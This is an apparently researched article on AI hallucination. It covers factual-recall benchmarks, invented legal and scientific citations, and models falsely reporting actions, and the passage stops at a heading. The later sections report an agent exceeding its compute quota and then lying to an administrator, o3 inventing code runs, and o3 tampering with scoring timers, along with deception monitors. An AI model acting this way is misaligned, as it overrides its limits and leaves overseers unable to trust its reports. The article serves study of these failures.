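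Carbon answered fewer questions correctly than either Claude model, but its net score was higher because it gave fewer false answers. Argon was even more cautious. It wasn't in the top three, so its net score was at most 46 and its accuracy at most about 49%. Per 100 questions, Carbon therefore gave at least nine more correct answers than Argon and at most about three more false ones.

Voss gives Carbon's rate as 4.2% and dates the result to 7 November 2026. But Artificial Analysis lists 11% for Carbon on version 1.1 and 4% for Argon, and its methodology describes no later revision that could explain such a drop. Voss calls 4.2% the lowest rate among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, which fits Argon better. The likeliest explanation is that the article gives Argon's figure for Carbon by mistake. Carbon gave false answers to about 4.6% of all questions, which is close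 to 4.2% but doesn't match it.

Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on roughly 22% of a set of complex questions, citing a Stanford report that drew on AA-Omniscience. Artificial Analysis lists that figure as Grok 4.20's hallucination rate, so it is a share of the questions the model didn't answer correctly, and the share of all questions would be lower.

*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that in November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol had 55%. Only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra's earlier rate of 51% came from the first version of the test, so the higher 59% doesn't show that OpenAI's models had become more prone to guessing.

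The gap between Astra and Sol may not mean much either. Artificial Analysis asks each of the 3,000 questions once, so if a model misses about 1,000, chance alone could easily move a rate near 59% by three points in either direction. The gap between Carbon and Opus 5.5 is far too large to be due to chance.

### Long conversations, with and without search

Short recall questions leave out much of how people use chatbots. HalluHard, a 2026 benchmark by Fan, Delsad and colleagues, tests conversations instead. It starts from 950 questions about court cases, research, medical guidelines and programming, then asks follow-up questions. The model has to cite sources for its factual claims, and an automated judge retrieves those sources and checks whether they support the claims.

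Claude Opus 4.5 with web search did best, but about 30% of its checked claims still failed, compared with about 60% without search. Search helps a model find a real source, but the model can still misreport what the source contains. Mistakes can also carry over into later replies, because the model's earlier replies are part of its input.

HalluHard's rates are much higher than the 4.8% that OpenAI reported for GPT-5, and the gap would be wider if both used the same unit. OpenAI counted responses with at least one error, while HalluHard counts individual claims. If each claim had a 5% chance of being false, independently of the others, a response with ten claims would contain an error about 40% of the time. But Fan and colleagues chose difficult questions, while OpenAI used ordinary prompts. They also failed claims whose sources didn't support them, even if the claims were true. The HalluHard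 results predate the models of late 2026, so they don't show how Carbon or GPT-6.2 Astra would do.

### Whether more capable models guess more

The most accurate models have often been frequent guessers. The table shows the most accurate model at three points during the first version of AA-Omniscience. The false-answer shares, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy and Fable 5.1's hallucination rate are calculated from published scores.

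| Most accurate model | Right | Wrong, as a share of all questions | Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 54% | 41% | 88% |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | 57% | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67% | 24% | 73% |

In under a year, the share of all questions that the leading model answered incorrectly fell by about two fifths. Most of the drop came from greater knowledge, since all three models still guessed most of the time when they lacked the right answer.

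Guessing raises accuracy, which helps explain why models that guess often lead on that measure, but the effect is probably small. When Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to guess on SimpleQA, only about one in eleven of its extra attempts added a correct answer. At that rate, Carbon would gain about three points of accuracy by guessing on every question it declined, and would still be behind Opus 5.5.

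But a model can be capable without guessing often. In November 2026, Carbon scored 60 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of knowledge, science, coding and office work, and Opus 5.5 scored 59. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%, and Opus 5.5's was 50%. Avoiding hallucination counts for 5% of the index, which adds about two points more to Carbon's score than to Opus 5.5's. Without that component, their scores would still be within about a point of each other. Index score and hallucination rate both improved from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra.

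These comparisons can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because two releases may also differ in size, pretraining text, fine-tuning examples and the amount of reasoning they do before answering. For example, o3 and GPT-5 with reasoning both went through large-scale reinforcement learning, yet OpenAI reported more false answers for o3 than for its predecessor and far fewer for GPT-5. The amount of such training can't explain both results by itself, but the kind of reward, better pretraining or better use of search might. Controlled comparisons of the same model before and after reinforcement learning are better evidence, although most have used much smaller models.

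Developers may also have started to train models for tests like this one. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) credits part of that model's gain on the Intelligence Index to fewer hallucinations. The current index gives a weight of 10% to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to the share of unanswered or missed questions on which the model avoids a false answer. If c is a model's accuracy and h its hallucination rate, both as fractions, replacing an abstention with a guess raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above

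1 / (1 + 2(1 − c) − h)

For a model with 60% accuracy, this threshold is 59% if the hallucination rate is 10%, and 77% if the rate is 50%. For Fable 5.1, with an accuracy of 68% and a hallucination rate of about 69%, the threshold is above 100%, so even replacing an abstention with an answer certain to be right would slightly lower the score. The right answer raises accuracy, but it also removes a question from the denominator of the hallucination rate, which raises that rate.

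## Invented references and court cases across model generations

AA-Omniscience began in November 2025, so it does not cover most of the first three years of chatbots. Records of invented references go back to 2023, when researchers began counting them. A Stanford team has since run the original prompts on models from autumn 2026.

References are useful for studying fabrication because their form is fixed. A model that has read many reference lists can put authors, title, journal and year in the right order whether or not the work exists. But a reader can usually check whether it exists by looking up the title.

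### Invented, garbled and misused references

An invented reference names a work that doesn't exist. A garbled one names a real work but gets a detail wrong, such as the year or the DOI, the code that identifies a publication online. A misused one names a real work that doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

These errors need different checks, as Hicks (2026) explains for law in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*. A tool from the non-profit Free Law Project compares citations with more than 18 million in its CourtListener database. The tool finds invented cases, but someone has to read a real case to learn whether a brief misuses it. A brief can also accurately cite a case that a later court has overturned. Lawyers check for this with a citator, an index of how later courts treated each decision.

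The line between invented and garbled isn't always clear. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, compared each reference with the closest records in two scholarly databases and scored the match as

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v

Here t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap in authors' surnames, y the agreement on the year and v the similarity of the journal or conference names, each from 0 to 1. A reference that scores 0.85 or more counts as an existing work, one that scores below 0.60 counts as a fabrication, and anything in between is unresolved. A reference with the right title and authors, a year that is off by one and the wrong journal scores 0.875 and passes. One with a title similarity of 0.8, half the authors, the right year and the wrong journal scores 0.73 and is unresolved, since it could be a badly garbled reference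 or an invention that resembles a real paper.

The researchers looked up 35 unresolved references by hand and found that 16 were fabricated and 4 were real, while 15 remained uncertain. A study's fabrication rate can therefore depend heavily on how researchers count uncertain cases.

### Literature reviews from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1

Walters and Wilder (2023) had ChatGPT produce brief literature reviews, then searched for each reference to see whether the work existed. They found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations were fake, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Among the citations to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. So only about 26% of GPT-3.5's citations were both real and free of such errors, compared with about 62% of GPT-4's.

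GPT-4o, a later model, did not have a lower fabrication rate. Linardon and colleagues (2025) had it write six literature reviews on three mental-health disorders and found that 19.9% of the 176 references were fabricated. Of the rest, 45% contained errors, often an incorrect or invalid DOI. But these reviews covered a narrower set of subjects than Walters and Wilder's study, so the two results don't show that progress had stopped.

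Zhao, Tang and Qian asked four models to write a paragraph with five references for each of 144 questions. The models had no search tools. The last column gives the results when the prompt also limited the years of publication, usually to a recent period of about five years.

| Model | Existing | Unresolved | Fabricated | Existing, recent works only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 46.2% | 15.7% | 11.9% |
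| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 48.4% | 28.1% | 1.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 9.0% | 46.8% | 44.2% | 1.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.8% | 56.3% | 36.9% | 1.1% |

If the unresolved references in each row were fabricated as often as those in the hand-checked sample, GPT-4o's true fabrication rate would be about 50%, two and a half times the rate Linardon and colleagues found for the same model. Changing the prompt and checking method can therefore change the measured fabrication rate as much as moving to a new generation of models.

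At most 2.6% of the models' references fell outside the requested period, but very few of the works could be confirmed. A format check would have missed this problem. Recent papers have had less time to be cited, so the result fits the general finding that models are bad at recalling rarely mentioned facts.

Larger requests affected strong and weak models differently. When Zhao, Tang and Qian asked for a survey of a topic with eight references instead of five, the share of references that were real rose to 47.5% for Claude Sonnet but fell to 2% for Qwen. The two commercial models are probably much larger than the two open ones, so the test can't separate the effect of model size from other differences.

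Comparing model generations fairly requires giving them the same prompts. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the original set-ups of 50 well-known findings about language models, including Walters and Wilder's, on 20 newer models. These models came from eight developers and were released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend to the results by release date, then estimated how much of the original effect remained on 30 September 2026.

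*The Shelf Life of LLM findings* calls a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remains, so a fabrication rate of 55% would have to fall to 11% or lower. The finding on fabricated citations had expired by this definition. Recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, although some of the other models still did. In a commentary with the same title, Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best current models have fabrication rates at or close to zero.

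"Expired" describes the trend, so an expired finding can still be strong in individual models. The label also doesn't cover every invention that resembles a reference. Models sometimes name software packages that don't exist when they write code, and Queen and Zou class that finding as only weakened.

A fabrication rate measures the share of a model's citations that are invented, not how many references it gave or whether the works support its claims. A model could lower its rate by recalling more works or by citing only those it is sure of. Either would help readers avoid false references, but a model that cites less may leave out work they need.

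The repeated prompts also show why older fabrication rates should be reported with dates. Turner points to a study of university assessment, published in April 2026, that drew conclusions about generative AI from tests of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A paper can describe a model's errors correctly and still be a poor guide to the models people are using when it is published.

### Legal questions and legal research tools

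Studies in law have mostly counted several kinds of wrong answers, not just invented cases. In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked general chatbots specific questions about randomly chosen federal court cases. GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. Misstating the outcome of a real case counted as a hallucination, as did inventing a case.

Companies that sell legal research tools responded with retrieval-augmented generation, in which the tool searches the company's database for relevant documents and gives them to the model before it answers. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues found that such tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases, compared with 43% for GPT-4 without the databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites the tools' rates as evidence that retrieval doesn't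 remove the problem.

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as a hallucination if it was wrong or if it cited a source that didn't support it. Many of the hallucinations were therefore misused real references, and a tool could hallucinate in a third of its answers while inventing few cases. These rates aren't comparable with Walters and Wilder's 55%, which covers only works that don't exist.

Newer tests check finished legal work for errors. Hicks describes a 2026 test by the legal AI company Harvey, in which the strongest models wrote briefs based on real court records. The models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or conceded points the client didn't need to give up. A citation lookup tool wouldn't catch these errors because the cited cases are real.

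### Invented cases in court

The best-known early incident is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023, Judge P. Kevin Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty, both for the fake cases and because he found that the lawyers had consciously avoided learning the truth and had made misleading statements to the court. He wrote that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law'", a line that appeals courts have since quoted to other lawyers.

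Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, started a public database of such cases in April 2025 to find out how serious the problem was. It held about 712 decisions in late December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,334 by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

The database covers decisions in which a court discussed the use of AI and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, including some in which the use of AI remained unconfirmed. Many of these decisions end in a warning rather than a punishment. The database leaves out fake citations that no court noticed, so it can't show what share of filings contain one.

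Most entries involve people who represent themselves. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, downloaded the database in October and counted 885 American entries involving such people and 587 involving lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Where a court ordered a lawyer to pay, the median amount was $3,000 and the largest was about $110,000.

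The number of cases per quarter has started to fall, however. Robert gives 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. At that pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem for the courts, given how few cases there are overall.

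Part of the fall may disappear as Charlotin adds more cases from recent quarters. The 2026 figures add up to 1,390, which leaves about 940 of the current total for earlier years. That is over 200 more than the database held at the end of 2025, so if the quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, Charlotin must have found those extra cases later. The most recent quarters are likely to grow in the same way, though probably not enough to cancel out a fall this large.

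A tracker by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed British cases in October 2026, according to his *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026). A case the next month involved a senior prosecutor in England who had cited a precedent that didn't exist. The Guardian, quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), understood that the precedent came from an AI response that appeared during an internet search. Two High Court judges called the prosecutor's explanation unsatisfactory.

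### Invented references in scientific papers

Researchers can measure fabrication outside the laboratory by checking scientific papers, since millions of reference lists are open to inspection. Zhao, Wang and colleagues checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers for *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, and from PubMed Central, a collection of biomedical journal articles.

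The researchers searched for each title in two large databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search because of formatting errors or gaps in the databases, so they used the failure rate before chatbots as a baseline and counted only the excess. If 1% of references had no match before 2023 and 1.4% had none in a later month, they would estimate that 0.4% were invented, without claiming to know which ones.

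The table shows their estimates for August 2025.

| Archive | Invented, as a share of references | Invented references that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The researchers consider this a minimum, partly because they checked only whether the title exists and ignored garbled details. Their Google Scholar step may also miss some inventions because it accepts a title that several papers cite consistently, so an invented reference that other authors have copied can pass as real.

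Authors copied references this way before chatbots existed. Tay (2025), in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, cites an estimate that only about 20% of authors who cite a paper have read it, while the rest probably copy the reference from someone else. The baseline accounts for ordinary copying errors, provided they stayed about as common as before.

Invented references are spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers with some unmatched references, but no more than a tenth, rose by 3.6 percentage points. The share with at least half unmatched rose by only 0.1 points. This suggests that most authors accepted a few suggestions from a chatbot without checking them, rather than fabricating whole papers.

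Existing checks remove only some of these references. The team estimates that 78.8% of the non-existent citations in papers submitted to arXiv get past its moderators, who don't systematically check reference lists. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85.3% of their invented references remained.

A separate audit, *Fabricated citations* by Maxim Topaz and colleagues (The Lancet, May 2026), covered 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers and a more than twelvefold rise in the rate since 2023. About one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference in 2023. By early 2026 the figure was one in 277, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references,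 says analysis* (2026).

Topaz's team found about one fabrication in 24,000 references, far fewer than the roughly one in 370 that Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated for PubMed Central in August 2025. The periods differ, but most of the gap probably comes from the method. Topaz's team checked only references with a PubMed identifier and excluded the other 23%, according to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers*. An invented paper has no identifier of its own, so many fabricated references must have been among those excluded.

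The smaller count has the advantage of identifying particular references. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that when the team's system flagged a reference as fabricated, it was right about 91% of the time. But a fabricated reference didn't necessarily come from a chatbot. Topaz and colleagues also mention deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers.

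In 91% of the affected papers, only one or two references were fabricated, but one paper in the audit had 18 apparently fabricated references out of 30. Topaz told Retraction Watch that a correction may be enough if the fabricated references are incidental to the findings, and that journals should retract a paper if its conclusions depend on them. *Report: One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references* (Price, 2026) also quotes Hosseini, who thinks that inaccurate or biased citations to real papers are a bigger problem because nobody can yet detect them reliably.

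### Lower rates and more incidents

These counts don't contradict the fall in Queen and Zou's test. The number of recorded incidents is roughly

n × r × u × d

where n is the number of references that people get from models, r is the share that are invented, u is the share of those that users fail to remove, and d is the share that someone later detects. Suppose r falls from 20% to 2% while n rises from one million to 20 million. The models then produce 400,000 invented references instead of 200,000. If users also check less carefully because the models have become more reliable, u rises and the number grows further.

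There is good evidence that AI use has increased. In a survey of American law students working at firms over the summer, 96% said they used AI at work in 2026, compared with 80% a year earlier. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts show more signs of AI writing also have more invented references, with a correlation of 0.44. The same pattern holds for individual papers.

The tasks people use models for may matter as much as how often they use them. Scientists took up models as writing aids in early 2023, but invented references rose most steeply from mid-2024. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that this delay reflects the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which produce citations automatically. If they are right, search features initially made the problem worse by encouraging people to get references from models.

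Older and cheaper models probably contribute, given how badly the two small open models did in Zhao, Tang and Qian's test. Nobody has measured how much, because reference lists don't record which model an author used, and court decisions seldom identify the model either. Charlotin's database lists the tool as implied or unidentified for 466 of the 587 American entries that involve lawyers. Courts name ChatGPT most often, but they rarely have reason to record the version or whether it searched the web.

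Better detection has probably raised the court figures. Judges and opposing lawyers have known what to look for since *Mata*, and in 2024 the Free Law Project launched a service that lets developers check every citation in a brief automatically. Better detection can't explain the increase in invented references in scientific papers, because both audits used the same method for every year they covered.

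Zhao, Wang and colleagues' data end in August 2025, more than a year before Queen and Zou's results. A medical paper published in early 2026 may contain references that a model produced a year earlier, and a court can take months to rule on a filing. If the newest models have nearly stopped inventing references, the improvement would appear in the scientific record only later. The falling number of court cases in 2026 could be an early sign of this improvement.

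### How much is due to search

Part of the improvement comes from better models rather than web search. In Walters and Wilder's comparison, which predates routine web search in chatbots, the fabrication rate fell by two thirds from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. This drop can't be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because OpenAI also changed the pretraining, and a model that has stored more titles needs to invent fewer.

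On the same questions, the legal research tools hallucinated about a quarter to three fifths less often than GPT-4 without a database. In the HalluHard conversations, web search roughly halved Claude Opus 4.5's share of failed claims. Both comparisons include misused sources as well as invented ones, so the effect of search on invented references alone could be larger.

Specialised tools for finding papers produce almost no invented references. Tay, who heads data services at a university library in Singapore, tested 100 references from tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit and found that almost none were false. These tools retrieve real papers and use ordinary code, not the language model, to confirm each citation. In the remaining errors, the tools either copied small mistakes from the underlying index or cited real papers for claims those papers don't support.

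Legal tools that draw on a database have been less dependable. In *United States v. Farris*, an appeals case from April 2026, a lawyer admitted to using CoCounsel, a research assistant from Thomson Reuters. The court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal companies.

It is still unclear how much of the newest models' improvement comes from training and how much from search. The drop in fabrication in Queen and Zou's test would be entirely due to training if the models answered from memory, but search could explain much of it if they could look things up. Running each model with search on and off would settle this. Products that check references with code need to be considered separately, because the code can remove invented references even if the model produces as many as before.

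## Claims of actions the model never took

Models also claim to have done things they didn't do, such as running a test. The session log can reveal these false claims because it records each command the model issued and each result it received. If the log contains no test run, the model's claim to have run one is false, even if the code works.

A model that reports running a test it never ran usually has evidence to the contrary in its input, which includes its earlier commands and their results. A false report like this can do more harm than a wrong fact, because a programmer who believes the tests passed has less reason to run them.

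False reports can also hide something the model did. In a case from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini system card, Apollo Research gave an agent an urgent training job that needed more than its 100 computing credits, and told it not to change the quota. The agent raised the quota to 500. When a system administrator asked about the unusual usage, it replied that it had kept to the original limit and gave a false explanation for the job's success. Apollo had strongly pushed the agent to pursue its goal, so the case shows that these models can give such false accounts but doesn't establish how often they do.

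### Transluce's tests of o3

The best-known investigation of invented actions comes from Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory that tested a version of o3 before its release in April 2025. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (Chowdhury, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than a thousand conversations with the model, some held by people and the rest by language models instructed to probe for odd behaviour. Transluce then used Docent, its own analysis program, to search the transcripts for recurring patterns. This version of o3 had no code tool, so any claim that it had run a program could be identified as false without checking a log.

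In one conversation, a user asked for a random prime number. When the user questioned the answer, o3 claimed to have strong statistical evidence that the number was prime. When pressed further, it claimed to have checked the number in Python and showed the program's supposed output, including running times. The number was divisible by 3, but o3 still didn't admit that it had run nothing. It said that it had found a real prime but copied it incorrectly, and that the prime was lost because it had closed the Python session. In other conversations, o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, outside ChatGPT.

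The earlier reasoning models o1 and o3-mini made similar claims. Transluce found that OpenAI's reasoning models falsely claimed to have used a code tool more often than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which answer without long reasoning. The researchers designed many of these conversations to elicit such claims, so the results can be used to compare models but not to estimate how often ordinary users would encounter the claims.

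### Possible causes

Transluce suggested that rewards based only on outcomes may be partly responsible for these claims. Training that scores only the final answer doesn't penalize a false account of how the model reached it. A model that trains with a working code tool may also learn to write sentences such as "I checked this in Python", which are true during training but false when the tool is missing. Yin and colleagues' experiment fits this idea, since reinforcement learning on school mathematics made their model more likely to call tools it didn't have.

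Another proposed cause is that OpenAI's software discards a model's reasoning between turns, so its next input includes its earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it. If a user then asks how it found the prime, the model has no record to consult, and training may never have rewarded it for admitting this. That could explain why o3 defended its fabrications at such length. The explanation is weaker for false claims in a first reply, when the reasoning is still available.

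Imitation of human writing may also contribute. People who explain a result often mention running a script on their laptop or spending an afternoon on the problem, and a model trained on such text may add similar details that make no sense for a program. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that some false accounts may come from pretraining, but that reinforcement learning can also teach them, because a model that tricks a grader gets a high reward.

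Imitation should affect both OpenAI's reasoning models and its other models, so the difference between them fits the first two explanations better. But the groups differ in more than their rewards, and Transluce didn't train models to test any of the explanations.

### Missing images, broken tools and impossible tasks

OpenAI tried to remove the behaviour from GPT-5 by training it on tasks that were partly or entirely impossible and rewarding it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks that were far too large or needed a network connection the model didn't have. In others, OpenAI disabled the model's tools or made them return error codes. A third group left out something essential, such as the image a question was about.

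The system card then compares GPT-5's reasoning model with o3 in similar situations. For the image test, OpenAI removed every chart from CharXiv, a set of questions about scientific charts. The table shows the share of responses that OpenAI classed as deceptive, meaning they misrepresented the model's reasoning or actions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 with reasoning | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about missing images | 87% | 9% | 90% |
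| Browsing tasks with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |

In the coding test, GPT-5 did better than o3 on 10 of the 11 kinds of obstacle, but about one in six of its responses was still deceptive.

These tests closely resemble the training tasks, so they don't show how far the improvement extends. The gain was much smaller on the broader AbstentionBench. GPT-5 abstained in 53% of the cases where it should have, and o3 in 44%. The system card also has no results for a version of GPT-5 trained without the impossible tasks, so other changes may account for part of the drop.

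Training can't reinforce an admission that the model never makes, but o3 avoided a deceptive response on about 13% of the missing-image questions. If a model avoided deception at that rate on every question and made eight independent attempts at each, about two thirds of the sets of eight would contain at least one non-deceptive response. OpenAI doesn't describe its training algorithm, but a model like o3 would probably not need to learn the honest answer from scratch.

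Rates like these also depend on what counts as deception. Apollo Research tested GPT-5 with its own impossible coding task. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* explains that the company later adopted a stricter definition of deception for this task, so results under the two definitions are not comparable, even for the same model.

### Deceptive reasoning in ordinary conversations

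OpenAI also looked for deception in conversations typical of real use. A system monitoring the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of o3's responses and about 2.1% of responses from a near-final version of GPT-5. This drop of just over half was smaller than in any of the three tests. The categories of deception range from minor to more serious, and not all involve invented actions. GPT-5 did worse than o3 in one category, deciding not to cite sources when its instructions required them, though in many of those cases it had no relevant source to cite.

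On an internal test set, the monitor caught 84% of the deceptive conversations, and 81% of its flags were correct. If it did equally well on real conversations, the true rates would be close to the flagged ones. But when deception is rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the flags. If the monitor wrongly flagged one honest response in 100, nearly half of GPT-5's flags would be mistakes, and the true rate would have fallen by about 70% instead of 56%.

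The monitor also depends on reasoning that reveals the deception. Models that answer directly have no such reasoning to check, so a low rate of detected deception in those models would be weak evidence that they are more honest.

### Searching for prompts that produce false reports

A model can pass ordinary tests and still invent actions in response to unusual prompts. *WeirdChat*, a catalogue from Transluce (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), searched automatically for prompts that elicit harmful or unexpected behaviour in six open models, including Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemma 4 31B. One of its categories was misrepresenting the model's own actions.

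The team used two methods to search for prompts that produced a chosen behaviour. One used access to the model's internal workings to revise prompts repeatedly, bringing them closer to producing the behaviour. The other generated and tested a very large number of prompts without such access. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, then answered a list of yes-or-no questions to decide whether each response showed the behaviour.

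Automated searches tend to exploit any gap in the judge's instructions. For example, an early version of the judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as self-harm. People therefore reviewed the transcripts from each search, and a language model revised the instructions until the judge consistently agreed with the reviewers. Instructions for spotting false claims about code similarly need to distinguish predictions, such as "this program should print 7", from reports, such as "I ran this program and it printed 7".

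The catalogue contains more than 175,000 transcripts grouped into over 1,300 patterns. Chowdhury and colleagues sampled many new responses to estimate how often each pattern produces its behaviour. Some patterns produce it in 1% of responses and others in almost all. These rates apply to prompts that the search had already selected, so they don't show how common the behaviour is in everyday use.

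The search found prompts that made Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not. After roughly a million attempts, it had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users in anger, and after about 920,000 attempts, none that made it recommend hard drugs.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, checked this result by a different route. They reasoned that a model should learn a behaviour more easily if it already has a tendency towards it. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen on 500 examples of one of the three behaviours at a time, using a small set of added parameters and updating only a random fraction p of them. A judge scored the responses to 50 separate prompts, and the researchers calculated

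R = score after training a fraction p of the added parameters / score after training all of them

Before fine-tuning, Qwen scored at most 1 out of 100 on each of three behaviours (false claims about running code, angry outbursts and recommendations of hard drugs), so an auditor using these prompts would have had no warning. With 5% of the added parameters, R was 0.64 for the false claims and zero for the other two. Angry outbursts first appeared at 10%, with an R of 0.24, and recommendations of hard drugs at 15%, with an R of 0.11.

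The two methods agree, but fine-tuning is weaker evidence than the prompts. Claiming to have run code may be easier to learn than abusing a user, regardless of the model's existing tendencies. The examples also came from different models, Claude Haiku 4.5 for the false claims and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for the rest. A similar test on a model that never invents code runs would help rule out these explanations. Kane and colleagues included such comparison models in other experiments but not this one, and they haven't established how often their method gives false alarms.

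A much smaller test found the same problem in an earlier Qwen model. *How do you know an LLM actually used its tools* reports that Qwen3 claimed to have used search tools it didn't have and made up results, while Llama models and Kimi did not. Each condition had only 6 to 14 trials, so the comparison between models is tentative.

### Incidents reported in 2026

OpenAI continued to run the deception tests from the GPT-5 system card on later models. By GPT-5.4 Thinking, it had added tests for two other behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1 Thinking: asking for unnecessary confirmations and using a calculator tool to avoid giving citations.

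OpenAI began publishing reports on individual incidents in September 2026, when it released *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Constantin (2026), in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, summarises them as cases of models hiding mistakes and making up data. The reports also cover other problems, such as an agent that removed an "obligation to be subservient", which Forlini (2026) mentions in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*.

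The reports are evidence that a year of further training after GPT-5 did not eliminate false accounts of work. They can't show whether such accounts became rarer, because OpenAI chose which incidents to publish, and a rate can't be calculated from a handful of cases without the total number of tasks.

### What a log lets a grader check

During training, the software that runs a model's tools can record every call. If the final message says the tests passed, a grading program can search the log for a test run after the last code change and read its result. This check requires no knowledge of the world, so an obscure subject is no harder to check than a familiar one. The grader should therefore catch a much larger share of false reports than of false facts. If it catches nine in ten, false reports lower the model's reward on average as long as the penalty for each one caught is more than a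 ninth of the reward gained from each one missed.

Impossible tasks are even easier to grade because the developer doesn't have to check a log. If the developer has deleted the image that a model is asked to describe, any description the model gives is invented.

A log can correct a model only if the grader compares it with what the model wrote. A check that runs hidden tests on a finished program gives the same score whether or not the accompanying message is accurate. The false reports from o3 are therefore consistent with logs being useful for training.

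GPT-5's results partly support the expectation that false reports should fall faster than false facts. OpenAI reported that, on SimpleQA without web access, o3 gave false answers to 46% of all questions and GPT-5 with reasoning to 40%, a relative fall of 13%. The relative falls in the three deception tests were five to seven times as large. But in longer factual answers, GPT-5 made less than a fifth as many errors as o3, even without web access. So false reports fell faster than false answers to hard, obscure questions, but not faster than factual errors in general. A model can leave a doubtful detail out of a long answer, but with a one-line question it can only answer or abstain.

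A log also can't verify every claim a model makes about its work. It can show that the model opened a file, but not whether "I reviewed it carefully" is a fair description. A grader that checks only whether a tool call took place would accept a pointless call. GPT-5.1 used a calculator to avoid citations, so even a real tool call can serve a purpose the developer didn't intend.

Agents can also tamper with the records. The evaluator METR asked o3 to make a program run faster on a graphics chip, and detected tampering with the scoring in 5 of 24 runs. For example, o3 altered the timing functions to record a very short running time. Anthropic observed agents in simulated workplaces altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. A log is reliable evidence only if the agent can't edit it, and test results that the agent's own code produces need a separate check.

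When a model claims an action that would leave no trace in a log, a developer may have to rely on the model's own account. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early attempt to train models to report when they take shortcuts.

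## Lying, bullshit or honest error

If an assistant says it ran a test and the log shows no test run, a programmer may well conclude that it lied. The same programmer would probably call it a mistake if the assistant gave someone's birthday wrong. "Lie" and "mistake" imply different causes, so the choice of word affects where a developer looks for a remedy.

### What each description requires

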